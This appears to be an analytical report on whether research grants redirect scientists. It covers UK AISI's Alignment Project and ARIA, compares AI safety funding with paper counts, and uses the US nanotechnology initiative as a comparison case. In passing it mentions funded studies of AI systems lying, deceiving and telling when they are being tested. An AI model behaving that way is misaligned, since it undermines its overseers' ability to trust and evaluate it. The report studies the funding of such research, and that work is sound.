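People who had come in from other industries fared worse after the change. A team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how those chains operate. ARIA left the topic before the researchers did. It let all the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few, but the large second phase that might have kept such teams in the field never happened.

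### What AISI asked of each discipline

AISI set out to recruit from many fields. *The Alignment Project*, the notice on the government's grants website, advertised funding for researchers in disciplines from computer science to cognitive science. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI sorted the more specific questions under these by discipline and told readers to go straight to their own discipline. It also encouraged anyone who saw a connection with their own research to apply.

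Theoretical computer scientists have studied a version of AISI's problem for decades, which is how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. People will face this problem if AI systems become much more capable than humans. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The full argument may be too long for the person to check, but the debaters can narrow it down to one disputed step that the person can understand. Theorists can study when the honest debater has a winning strategy and when no method of this kind can work.

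Economists study rules that lead self-interested people to behave well, and the same mathematics may apply to AI systems with their own aims. Cognitive scientists know about the mistakes human judges make. AISI recruited advisers from several fields, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar.

The list helped some researchers more than others. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* said that it concentrated on areas the AI safety community underrates, but acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about debate and similar ways to supervise AI. It attributed the uneven detail mostly to what AISI's staff and collaborators had worked on. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate. A complexity theorist therefore got a set of fairly well-defined problems, while researchers in some other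 fields had to work out more of how their work connected to alignment.

AISI did make the later stages easier for outsiders. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants with their plans and budgets before the final review, and it offered winners regular access to an alignment researcher.

### Economists with a new question, physicists with a new use

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three winning projects in detail. One comes from LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, so it is weak evidence of whether the funding reached researchers outside AI safety. The other two come from universities.

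Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of them. They are economists known for information design, the study of how to influence people's choices by choosing what information they receive. Bergemann's earlier papers include *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), on how platforms profit from what users reveal about one another. In February 2025, five months before the call, he and two colleagues posted *The Economics of Large Language Models*, on how companies should price access to chatbots.

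The new project is about designing institutions and rules around AI systems, and part of it concerns "memory design". A company can make an AI system forget, which employers can't do with their staff. For example, a system that can't remember its first answer will have more trouble keeping a lie consistent when people ask the same question again. Bergemann and Morris are applying their existing methods to a question that is new for them and far from the pricing of chatbots. Theirs is the best case of redirection among the four teams, though Bergemann was interested in language models before he received the funding.

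Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford lead the other project. Silverstein first became known for her work in string theory and cosmology, the kind of outside background the programme sought, but she had already moved into machine learning by 2022. That year, she and Bruno De Luca published *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, which introduced the method AISI is now paying to test.

Training a neural network is a search for settings that make its errors small. Most training methods behave like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops in a valley that is hard to predict. In Silverstein and De Luca's method, the ball keeps its energy and never settles, and physics can be used to calculate the probability of finding it in each region. The project will try this method on larger models, then test whether it can steer training toward well-behaved solutions. The work on larger models could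 have appeared in an ordinary machine-learning proposal, but the steering test addresses a new question about safety. Ganguli, too, had received alignment funding before, since Open Philanthropy lists him among the recipients of its call for work on deep learning.

### How many were new to the subject?

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its announcement of the awards gives the winners' fields, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but not the number who had worked on AI safety before. A researcher's field is a poor guide to whether they had done so, as Silverstein's case shows.

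The awards that recipients have described fund a mixture of work. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects in the scheme. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist in Toronto, will test how AI systems learn by generating data from simulated particle physics, where researchers know the right answer. This may be useful for alignment, but it is mainly research on learning in general. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will use statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often language models fail in ways that ordinary tests would never catch. Brooks notes that these methods are standard in statistics but underused for language models.

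Ben Van Roy of Stanford will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. In 2023 he had co-written *RLHF and IIA*, on how training a chatbot on people's preferences can reward answers they don't want, although his department, management science and engineering, sounds remote from AI safety.

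Some of the staff funded by the grants may be new to AI safety. One grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years to study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

AISI could measure the effect of its money unusually well by comparing projects on either side of the funding cutoff. Irving (2025) wrote in November that about 100 applications were very promising but that the fund was £13–17 million short. New partners then added £12 million. At an average of £450,000 per project, that paid for about 27 of the 60 awards, but 41 shortlisted proposals were still not funded.

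### Budgets, payments and unfinished work

Most of the published sums are plans or ceilings, and none of them shows how much money researchers have received.

| Sum | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| £59 million | ARIA's stated backing for all of Safeguarded AI |
| £3.5 million | Ceiling for the first year of ARIA's theory projects |
| £14.2 million | Available for ARIA's software teams in 2025 |
| £18 million | Planned award for machine learning, since cancelled |
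| £22 million | ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects |
| £27 million | Total for the Alignment Project's first round |

The £14.2 million figure comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), which put the expected number of funded teams at three to six. AISI first called the £27 million "available" and later, in *The Alignment Project*, described it as awarded. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, so not all of it is public money. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also partners.

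By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed seven of the first 18 theory projects as closed, including Kammar's and Zanasi's. The papers these researchers publish over the next few years will provide the first evidence of whether they keep working on guarantees for AI after their projects end, or only on the mathematics. The cybersecurity projects are too new to judge.

The Alignment Project's winners have had their grants for less than a year, so it will not be clear until about 2028 whether the economists and physicists will stay in the field. AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but by August it said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research and would remain an adviser. Some of AISI's alignment researchers are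 joining him, so the newcomers may lose some of their intended mentors.

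## Money and papers compared across the whole field

If grants lead researchers to new topics, the money for a topic should usually arrive a few years before most of its papers, but the papers should come first if funders mostly follow researchers. A public dataset from July 2026 allows a rough comparison because it covers both grants and papers across AI safety. It records $763.6 million in itemized grants and a rise in safety papers from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025.

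The compiler counted papers by searching arXiv, where AI researchers post much of their work, for safety phrases in titles and abstracts. Each matching paper counts once, in the year it was posted. Separate searches cover 23 topics, and a paper can appear in several of them, so the topic counts don't add up to the total. The funding data consist of 79 entries, each with a funder, a year, an amount and, where possible, a topic. The compiler left $268.5 million of venture capital for safety start-ups out of the funding total because investors expect that money back.

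| Papers per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Recorded grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | $763.6 million |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | $1.04 million |
| Learning from human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 | None |

At first sight, funding and the number of papers seem largely unrelated. The number of papers on learning from human feedback grew 71-fold with no recorded grants. In the dataset, yearly spending on technical safety by Open Philanthropy, the main funder, peaks at $81.7 million in 2021 and falls to about $28 million in 2024, while the number of papers rises sixfold. Coefficient Giving later reported $46 million for 2024, which is still a large drop from the 2021 peak.

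The grants may still have had an effect. A student who began a doctorate on a 2021 grant would publish most of the resulting papers between 2023 and 2026, when the count began rising sharply. Yearly totals for the whole field can't show whether that rise was a delayed effect of the grants or had other causes, so looking at single topics helps.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained model. According to the dataset, it has about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. The compiler calculated this as

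topic's papers ÷ (field's average papers per dollar × topic's dollars).

The result depends heavily on the dataset's total of $1.04 million for the topic, which is far too low. David Bau's group at Northeastern University received $562,128 from Open Philanthropy in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* (2024) lists another grant of $1,095,017. These two grants to one professor exceed the dataset's total.

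The same database lists other large grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and $1 million for a Harvard team that studies whether language models form an internal picture of their users (Open Philanthropy lists the second under interpretability, controllability and safety). Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* records another $737,000. The five grants total $6.04 million, and the dataset can include at most one of them in full.

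Government money is missing too. NSF gave Northeastern $9 million for a shared platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. With that grant and the other five, interpretability has at least $15.04 million, and the ratio falls to roughly

37 × 1.04 ÷ 15.04 ≈ 2.6.

This correction is rough because other topics are probably missing grants too, which would change the field's average. It also leaves out the 2021 call. Six of the 24 recipients on the first list of awards that Good Ventures paid for appear to have worked on interpretability. If they received average amounts, their grants would add about $3.6 million.

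The grants from the 2021 call didn't start this line of research, but they may well have helped it grow. Bau had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2017, and in 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published their first work on "circuits", small groups of connected units that do a recognisable job. The awards came in April 2022, when the topic had fewer than 100 papers a year, and most of the growth came later.

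The growth is probably exaggerated because the compiler searched for terms that became common only recently, such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders". The compiler sensibly left out the word "interpretability" on its own, because it brought in too much general machine learning. A 2017 paper like Bau's *Network Dissection* would probably not match the search terms, while a similar paper from 2025 would.

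### Evaluations

The dataset shows no grants for evaluations before 2024 and then about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, so funders seem to have created the topic in two years.

Most of the money, however, isn't grants to researchers. Canada's AI safety institute accounts for $36.5 million, its stated budget for five years, and Australia's for $19.7 million over four. Together they make up 58% of the total. These institutes will do many things besides testing models, and much of the money was still unspent in 2025. Another $9.2 million comes from the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations support. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* shows that the larger of the fund's two rounds also covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and synthetic content. One of the funded projects detects dangerous proteins.

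The dataset is also missing actual evaluation grants. It includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy under this heading, although Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks paid out $25 million. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) lists $2,937,000 from that call, and its *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) lists $2,077,350 for a similar test. Replacing the Canadian and Australian budgets with the $25 million gives about $65 million, which is still a steep rise.

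The claim that there was nothing before 2024 is also wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records $1,535,480 in June 2023 for a new organisation that would test models for deception. (This may be the $1.5 million in the dataset, in which case the compiler's own entries contradict the claim.) ARC Evals, now METR, had started such work in 2022. The government institutes later put public money into a practice that a few small non-profits had already established. Most of the money for this topic came after the first researchers had started, though some of it may still bring in many more.

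This funding has not produced many conference papers so far. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, found only 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often publish their results as reports instead, and the largest sums are too recent to have produced much research of any kind.

### Learning from human feedback

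Learning from human feedback began as safety research and became the normal way to train a chatbot. The dataset's search covers papers on reward models, which predict what people will prefer, and on direct preference optimization, the method Ermon helped develop in 2023. A 2025 paper on making a customer-service bot more polite could easily match, so the 1,777 papers from that year are weak evidence of interest in safety.

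The lack of recorded grants is misleading here too. Christiano's $50,000 from the 2015 round supported closely related work, and seven recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call worked on improving human feedback. But grants on that scale can't explain a 71-fold increase. Companies needed the method for their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that it makes a system more helpful to users and less likely to embarrass its maker by insulting users. The later papers would have appeared without any safety grants, though a funder might reasonably count the spread of early safety work to nearly every laboratory as a success.

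### What the $763.6 million leaves out

The same problems affect the dataset's overall total. About $255 million, or a third of it, comes from four government budgets: the £100 million that Britain set aside for its AI taskforce, ARIA's £59 million, and the Canadian and Australian plans. The dataset still counts ARIA's budget in full, although ARIA cancelled an £18 million award from it. Another $144 million is yearly totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, rather than separate grants.

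The amount of an award can change after it is made, even when it goes to a named researcher. Good Ventures' *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) lists $72,062 for a postdoctoral position in Bau's laboratory and notes that the amount was updated two years after the award.

More than half of the money is not assigned to a research topic. The compiler put $326.1 million under field-building, which includes training programmes and general support, and left $83.6 million without a specific topic. Some of this money must have paid for work on interpretability and evaluations. For example, a fellowship that trains 30 people in interpretability leads to more papers on that topic, but its cost is counted under field-building.

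The dataset is also incomplete, most obviously for recent years. It includes $176.8 million in itemized grants from Open Philanthropy across all years, about half of what Coefficient Giving reports for AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 alone. It contains no funding data for 2026. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions a Coefficient Giving grant of $160 million, equal to a fifth of the dataset's total, after Timaeus, a small interpretability non-profit, merged with another organisation, Resolution.

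Trace, a larger database run by the funding platform Manifund, covers about $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants. It would be a better starting point for a study of this kind, but AI systems assigned most of its topic labels, so anyone comparing topics would have to check them first. Some of its totals are also guesses, for funders that don't report their donations.

Neither total includes what AI companies pay their own safety researchers, which could be the largest omission. A company that employed 100 of them at $500,000 each would spend $50 million a year on their salaries, more than Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2024, and computing would add to that.

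### Safety papers and all AI papers

AI research as a whole has also grown quickly, so some of the growth in safety papers would have happened even if safety's share of research had stayed the same. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides the best check. It used a language model to classify which of the 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019 were about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

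| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

If safety's share had stayed at its 2021 level, the 2025 conferences would have had

12,249 × 31 ÷ 4,674 ≈ 81 safety papers.

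They had 744. General growth therefore explains only a small part of the increase. The spread of a few phrases doesn't fully explain it either, because the language model could classify papers as safety research even if they didn't use those phrases. It could still have counted relabelled work as new, since it processed only titles and abstracts.

Other counts give very different totals. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 2,328 papers, while the 2026 dataset has 7,672 for 2021–2025. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude pick out those on safety. This method favours papers connected to the starting list. The author thinks most of the papers aren't substantive and blames academic careers,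 which reward publication whether or not it makes AI safer.

Estimates that define safety research more broadly show slower growth. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output rose by 312%, but safety stayed at about 2% of AI research. *AI safety*, an earlier count by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), found a marked increase after 2015, driven mainly by interpretability and explainable AI. The timing fits the first grants, but decision trees and fuzzy systems, both decades old, were among the most common keywords in the articles they found, so much of this literature probably had nothing to do with the new funders.

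ETO's *AI safety* also counts articles by country, and the counts make it harder to credit the grants with the growth in safety research. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors rose by 66% and those with British authors by 119%, compared with 365% for China and 1,481% for India. Most of the grant programmes were in the United States and Britain. The comparison is crude because the definition of safety research is very broad, India started from a low base, and AI research in general may have grown faster in China and India. But it shows that safety research can grow quickly where these funders are hardly present.

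### ChatGPT, access to models and company jobs

The most obvious explanation other than grants is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers then had a system with millions of users that produced false statements and could be prompted to break its rules. The number of safety papers in the dataset doubled in 2023, then more than doubled again. The biggest jump at the conferences came in 2024, which fits the release date because a paper often takes a year to go from idea to publication. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on language models in general grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024.

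ChatGPT also brought in funders. Britain's taskforce and the Canadian and Australian institutes were all set up after its release. Funding and the number of papers could therefore have risen together without either causing the other, and a simple correlation between them would overstate the grants' effect.

Better access to models probably mattered as well, especially for interpretability. Researchers can question ChatGPT through a website but can't see its internal workings. From 2023, Meta and other companies released capable models that anyone could download and inspect. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models. A student with a few graphics cards could now start without a grant. Access isn't entirely separate from funding, though, since NSF paid $9 million to expand it.

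AI companies and grant programs compete for the same researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites earlier research that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions had moved to industry. In the paper's own data, the share of papers at ten AI conferences that acknowledged industry money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The data end just before the number of safety papers rose sharply, so they can't show whether companies paid for that growth.

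Authorship suggests that the major AI companies didn't pay for most AI safety research. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most about a tenth of the total. Philanthropic grants don't appear to account for most of the papers either. Open Philanthropy is credited on 120 papers, or 5%, the Long-Term Future Fund on ten and the Future of Life Institute on eight.

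In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The rest came from researchers without such links, many of whom may have had ordinary science grants, which the team wasn't looking for. The team's search also missed around 10% of affiliations, but even a much better search would leave most of the growth outside the targeted programmes. If the targeted grants caused that growth, they did so indirectly, for example by paying for early papers that made a topic look worth studying.

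Industry's influence is easier to see in the choice of topics. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on human feedback and 24% on interpretability, two subjects that also grew a lot elsewhere. Only two papers were on safety by design, one was on building models that misbehave to study them, and none was on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues doubted that companies' incentives to work on these three topics would grow much, and thought progress might be slow without outside funding.

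The effect of grants would be easier to detect in those neglected topics. ARIA's programme, for instance, is largely about safety by design. If papers on that topic become much more common over the next few years, ARIA's money will be a more plausible cause than it would be for another paper on human feedback.

### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

A count of papers also can't show whether the research measures safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure something distinct or mostly reflect how capable a model is. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

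Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. One was TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods that Owain Evans helped create. A company could train a larger model with no new safety method, watch its TruthfulQA score go up, and report progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It relabels the result without changing the research. Other benchmarks, including some for bias and for resistance to users who try to get around a model's safeguards, correlated much less with general ability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

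A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer harmful answers, which benefits patients whether the improvement is called safety or capability. The correlation can also change as models change. When Evans and his colleagues published TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. Researchers learned something from the test that ordinary capability scores would have hidden, though it later became less informative. Delaney and colleagues wrote two months after *Safetywashing* that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

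Companies will make their models more capable without grants, so a grant to improve a score that rises with capability probably pays for something that would have happened anyway. NSF ruled out such projects in its 2023 programme.

The criticism applies less to Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks, which were presented as tests of capability. A higher score on Stanford's cybersecurity test, for example, is a warning rather than an improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly a new safety benchmark correlates with general capability. A funder could ask for the same figure in a grant report, with little extra work for the recipient.

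## Nanotechnology after the US National Nanotechnology Initiative

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter on the scale of billionths of a metre. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to expand and coordinate American research on it, and funding began with the 2001 budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts total funding for 2001–2015 at about $20.9 billion, roughly 3,000 times what the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015.

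By 2003 Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the term "nanotechnology", was complaining that scientists used it to get money for work they had been doing for decades. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about AI safety in 2017. Nanotechnology is the better case for testing whether researchers relabel existing work to get funding, because the National Nanotechnology Initiative is much larger and has been running since 2001.

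### A subject defined by size

The White House budget office had to tell agencies which research to count as nanotechnology. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), the first outside review of the initiative, quotes the office's definition, which covers work at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres on structures that have novel properties because of their size. A nanometre is about the width of ten hydrogen atoms side by side.

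A size limit covers work in several disciplines. A chemist who makes catalyst particles 20 nanometres wide, an engineer who shrinks transistors and a biologist who studies a protein all work at roughly the right scale. The requirement for novel properties should exclude some of this work, but it is much harder to check than size. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007), a history of the field, notes that most biological research deals with events at this scale, though nobody used to consider it nanotechnology. Similarly, Schummer and Baird (2004), in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, note that some fifteen years earlier, people would have associated research on making new materials at the nanometre scale with synthetic chemistry or materials science.

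The broad definition of nanotechnology helped officials win support, because a definition that suited only a few laboratories would have attracted far fewer supporters. *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Gallo, 2009) describes how Mihail Roco of NSF brought agencies and researchers together from 1996. Roco later wrote that one challenge of the 1990s had been "creating a chorus to support nanotechnology". After Congress approved the money, a White House staff member told Nextgov that getting scientists to come out in support had been the important thing (*Congress gives nod to nanotechnology*, 2000).

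The agencies gave up little by joining the initiative. According to the American Institute of Physics, the plan was to expand research that served each agency's own mission. The National Research Council concluded that the agencies had largely developed their parts of the plan separately, and it had trouble telling some parts' goals apart.

### How much of the money was new

The initiative has no budget of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, the initiative's funding total is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology. The total therefore rises when an agency funds more nanotechnology research or classifies more of its existing research as nanotechnology.

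Plenty of research that could be counted as nanotechnology predated the initiative. Gallo lists a Defense Department programme on extremely small electronics from the early 1980s and an NSF programme on nanoparticles that Roco proposed in 1990. The table uses the figures from the National Research Council review.

| Budget year | Reported funding | Increase | How much of the increase was new |
|---|---|---|---|
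| 2000 | $270 million | – | – |
| 2001 | $464 million | $194 million | Unknown |
| 2002 (estimate) | $605 million | $141 million | 70–75% |
| 2003 (request) | $710 million | $105 million | At most 23% |

Officials told the reviewers that 25–30% of the funding increase for 2002, or $35–42 million, came from reclassifying or reallocating money the agencies were already spending. Without that money, funding would have grown by about 22% that year rather than the official 30%.

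For 2003, they said that only NSF's and the NIH's increases included new money. NSF's request rose by $22 million and the NIH's by $2 million, so at least $81 million of the $105 million total increase came from elsewhere in the agencies' budgets. The Department of Energy alone reported an increase of $48 million.

The officials did not separate reclassifying from reallocating, which have very different effects on research. The Department of Energy can count an old catalysis project as nanotechnology without anyone in the laboratory having to change their work, but if it ends a project on large turbines and spends the money on nanotubes, some researchers probably have to change theirs.

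The level of funding before the initiative is uncertain too. The White House's *Nanotechnology R&D* states that funding before 2001 "can only be estimated". For the first year, Nextgov reported $423 million for the six original agencies in November 2000, but the figures for the same six add up to $456 million in the 2002 review. The agencies may have identified more of their work as nanotechnology after the vote. In 2008 the NIH adopted a new way of assigning projects to categories, which could change its nanotechnology total without any change in the research.

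A rough calculation gives a sense of the whole. If the agencies had simply gone on spending $270 million a year, they would have spent

15 × $270 million ≈ $4.1 billion

by 2015, or about a fifth of the $20.9 billion. The rest is growth, though some of that was also old work under the new heading. So relabelling by the agencies was common, especially in the early years, but it can't account for most of a budget that peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010.

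### Drexler's charge

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the word "nanotechnology", which a Japanese engineer had coined in 1974, to the public. Drexler wanted to build things atom by atom. Tiny machines called assemblers would put molecules together and could make almost anything, including more assemblers. People came to call this molecular manufacturing.

In June 2003 he said that "nanotechnology" had become little more than a marketing term. *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* quotes him as saying, "Work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology." Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject, agreed that scientists doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science were using the name to make their research look more impressive.

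Drexler had a stake in the matter. He had founded the Foresight Institute, a think tank that promoted the kind of project he had proposed, and little if any of the money was going to such work. The institute was still making the complaint years later. Its *The nanotechnology we were promised* accepts that the initiative's science deserved support, but objects that materials science, surface physics and chemistry got the money while "nanotechnology", in Drexler's sense, got none. A tenth of one percent of the budget, it argues, would have paid for a thorough study of whether molecular manufacturing was possible. That is about $1 million out of an annual budget of about $1 billion.

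Drexler's claim about relabelling still had support, since the agencies' own officials had admitted to some of it a year earlier. But he used "nanotechnology" in a sense that most scientists didn't share. A chemist who made nanoparticles both before and after 2001 was relabelling by anyone's standard, while one who took them up because of the initiative had changed topic, even if Drexler didn't consider the new topic nanotechnology.

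Many scientists thought Eric Drexler's assemblers would never work. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* quotes the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who called them "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". If Whitesides was right, the initiative was wise to fund other research.

### How a founding aim gets replaced

Grodal and O'Mahony (2017) ask in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* why fields that form around an ambitious goal so often fall short of it. Their explanation starts with the founders' need for support from many other communities when a goal is too big to achieve alone. Those communities bring their own goals.

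In a companion study, Grodal followed five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. The process went roughly like this:

1. The core groups, futurists and government officials, described the field broadly to attract money and prestige.
2. The money attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, who began to say that they belonged to the field too.
3. Some of these newcomers stretched the definition further, which let in still more people.
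4. The core groups now had to compete for money in a field they hardly recognised, so they tried to narrow the definition and keep others out.

The futurists had supplied the vision, but by the last step they were in a weak position because officials controlled the budgets and the official definition. *Bounding an emerging technology* points out that deciding whose work counts as nanotechnology affects funding, in connection with a public argument between Drexler and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley.

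Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, report that both Smalley and Roco were very hostile to Drexler's ideas, and suggest a political reason. In 2000, a few months after the initiative's launch, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating machines could get out of control, and proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. His proposal was hard to dismiss if such machines were possible, so it was convenient to conclude that they were not. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation, and the technical objections may have been enough to explain the hostility.

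Ordinary peer review could have displaced the aim of building an assembler even if nobody was hostile to it. The National Research Council's reviewers found that grant panels with limited money preferred proposals that were likely to reach their goals before the grant ran out. Young researchers said they practically had to prove a result before they could get money to look for it. NSF did offer a few grants for untested ideas, but they paid at most $100,000 for one year. Nobody could build an assembler on those terms, though a materials scientist could make a slightly smaller particle. The Council's reviewers noted that much of the good work in the field extended known techniques to smaller sizes.

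### Counting papers with "nano" in them

Title counts are the simplest evidence of what researchers did. Bennett and Sarewitz searched the Science Citation Index, a large database of journal articles, for titles containing "nano". They found 200–400 a year in the late 1980s, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. NSF grants with the prefix in their titles rose from at most a few dozen a year to almost 600.

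They attribute the growth partly to scientists relabelling their work for funding and partly to new instruments that made new kinds of research possible. In the early 1980s, for example, IBM researchers used a new type of microscope to image single atoms, and by 1990 others at the company had arranged atoms to spell its name. Counting titles can't show how much each cause contributed.

Counting titles can also mislead about timing. The number of titles more than quadrupled between 1990 and 1991, which Bennett and Sarewitz think was most likely a response to funders' growing interest. But NSF's first programme devoted to the subject began in 1991, with about $6 million, and the research it paid for would mostly have been published later. Scientists may have adopted the word in anticipation of funding, or the database may have changed how it recorded papers.

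Arora, Youtie and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*, measured how vocabulary changed over 21 years in a large collection of nanotechnology papers, including many that never used the prefix "nano". The share of papers with at least one "nano" term rose from under 10% in the early 1990s to nearly 80% by 2010.

Wider use of the prefix "nano" could by itself produce a large rise in the number of titles containing it. Suppose laboratories worldwide had published 1,000 papers on nanoscale research every year. A title search for the prefix would have found fewer than 100 of them at the start and almost 800 at the end, an eightfold rise with no increase in research.

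Part of the change in vocabulary reflects new research topics rather than relabelling. Carbon nanotubes, for example, became a major topic only after 1991, and papers about them can hardly avoid the prefix "nano". "Nanostructured catalyst", by contrast, may be a new name for an old kind of powder. Arora and colleagues conclude that the shared vocabulary has some scientific basis, but that their data can't fully separate it from the influence of policy and society.

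Patent counts have the same weakness. Mowery (2011), in *Nanotechnology and the US national innovation system*, reports that the official nanotechnology class grew from nothing to slightly more than 0.4% of patents by American organisations in 2001. He adds that this figure overstates the growth because the class includes patents that examiners would previously have put in other classes. In any case, nearly all research that led to a patent by 2001 must have started before the initiative.

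### Citations, acknowledgements and patents

Citations between disciplines are harder to fake than titles. A chemist who only adds "nano" to a title will keep citing other chemists, while one who starts building sensors for cancer cells will have to cite biologists. Many researchers have used citations and co-authorship to measure how far nanotechnology crosses disciplines. But a rise in such citations after 2001 wouldn't show that the initiative caused it. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* describes scientists in the 1990s who were already building three-dimensional structures out of DNA and using it to perform calculations.

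Funding acknowledgements would link individual papers to the initiative's grants, but Web of Science has usable acknowledgement data only from 2009, so they can't show how research changed when the funding began in 2001.

The strongest comparison comes from *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research* (Jung and Lee, 2014), which uses US nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007. It compares the change at American universities after the initiative began with the change at other institutions in the United States and abroad, using the same calculation as in the invented example of AI safety grants.

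Jung and Lee found that American universities drew more on knowledge from industry after the initiative. The universities' research also covered a narrower range of subjects, branched out less into new technologies and became less likely to produce breakthroughs. Jung and Lee suggest that the programme may have made university research more efficient but less innovative.

This is the best evidence that the initiative changed what researchers did, moving them toward safer and more familiar work. It matches what the National Research Council observed about reviewers in 2002.

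Relabelling could also produce part of this result. If universities began to describe ordinary materials research as nanotechnology after 2001, their nanotechnology patents would look less original on average, even if their research had not changed. The comparison removes this effect only if companies and foreign institutions relabelled their work as much as American universities did, but the universities had the most to gain from the new grants. Patents also leave out research that nobody expects to sell, although universities patent heavily in this field. According to Mowery, they hold more than 15% of American nanotechnology patents, compared with under 2% of all American patents between 1975 and 2002.

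### What the money built

The initiative's most visible results are research centres and networks. Gallo reports that by 2009 NSF was supporting 39 centres that did at least some nanoscale research, including 15 set up specifically for it. From 1994, NSF also funded a network of five university facilities where outside users could make very small devices. In 2003 it replaced this with a larger network, which grew to 13 sites. Another network, nanoHUB, let researchers run simulations online.

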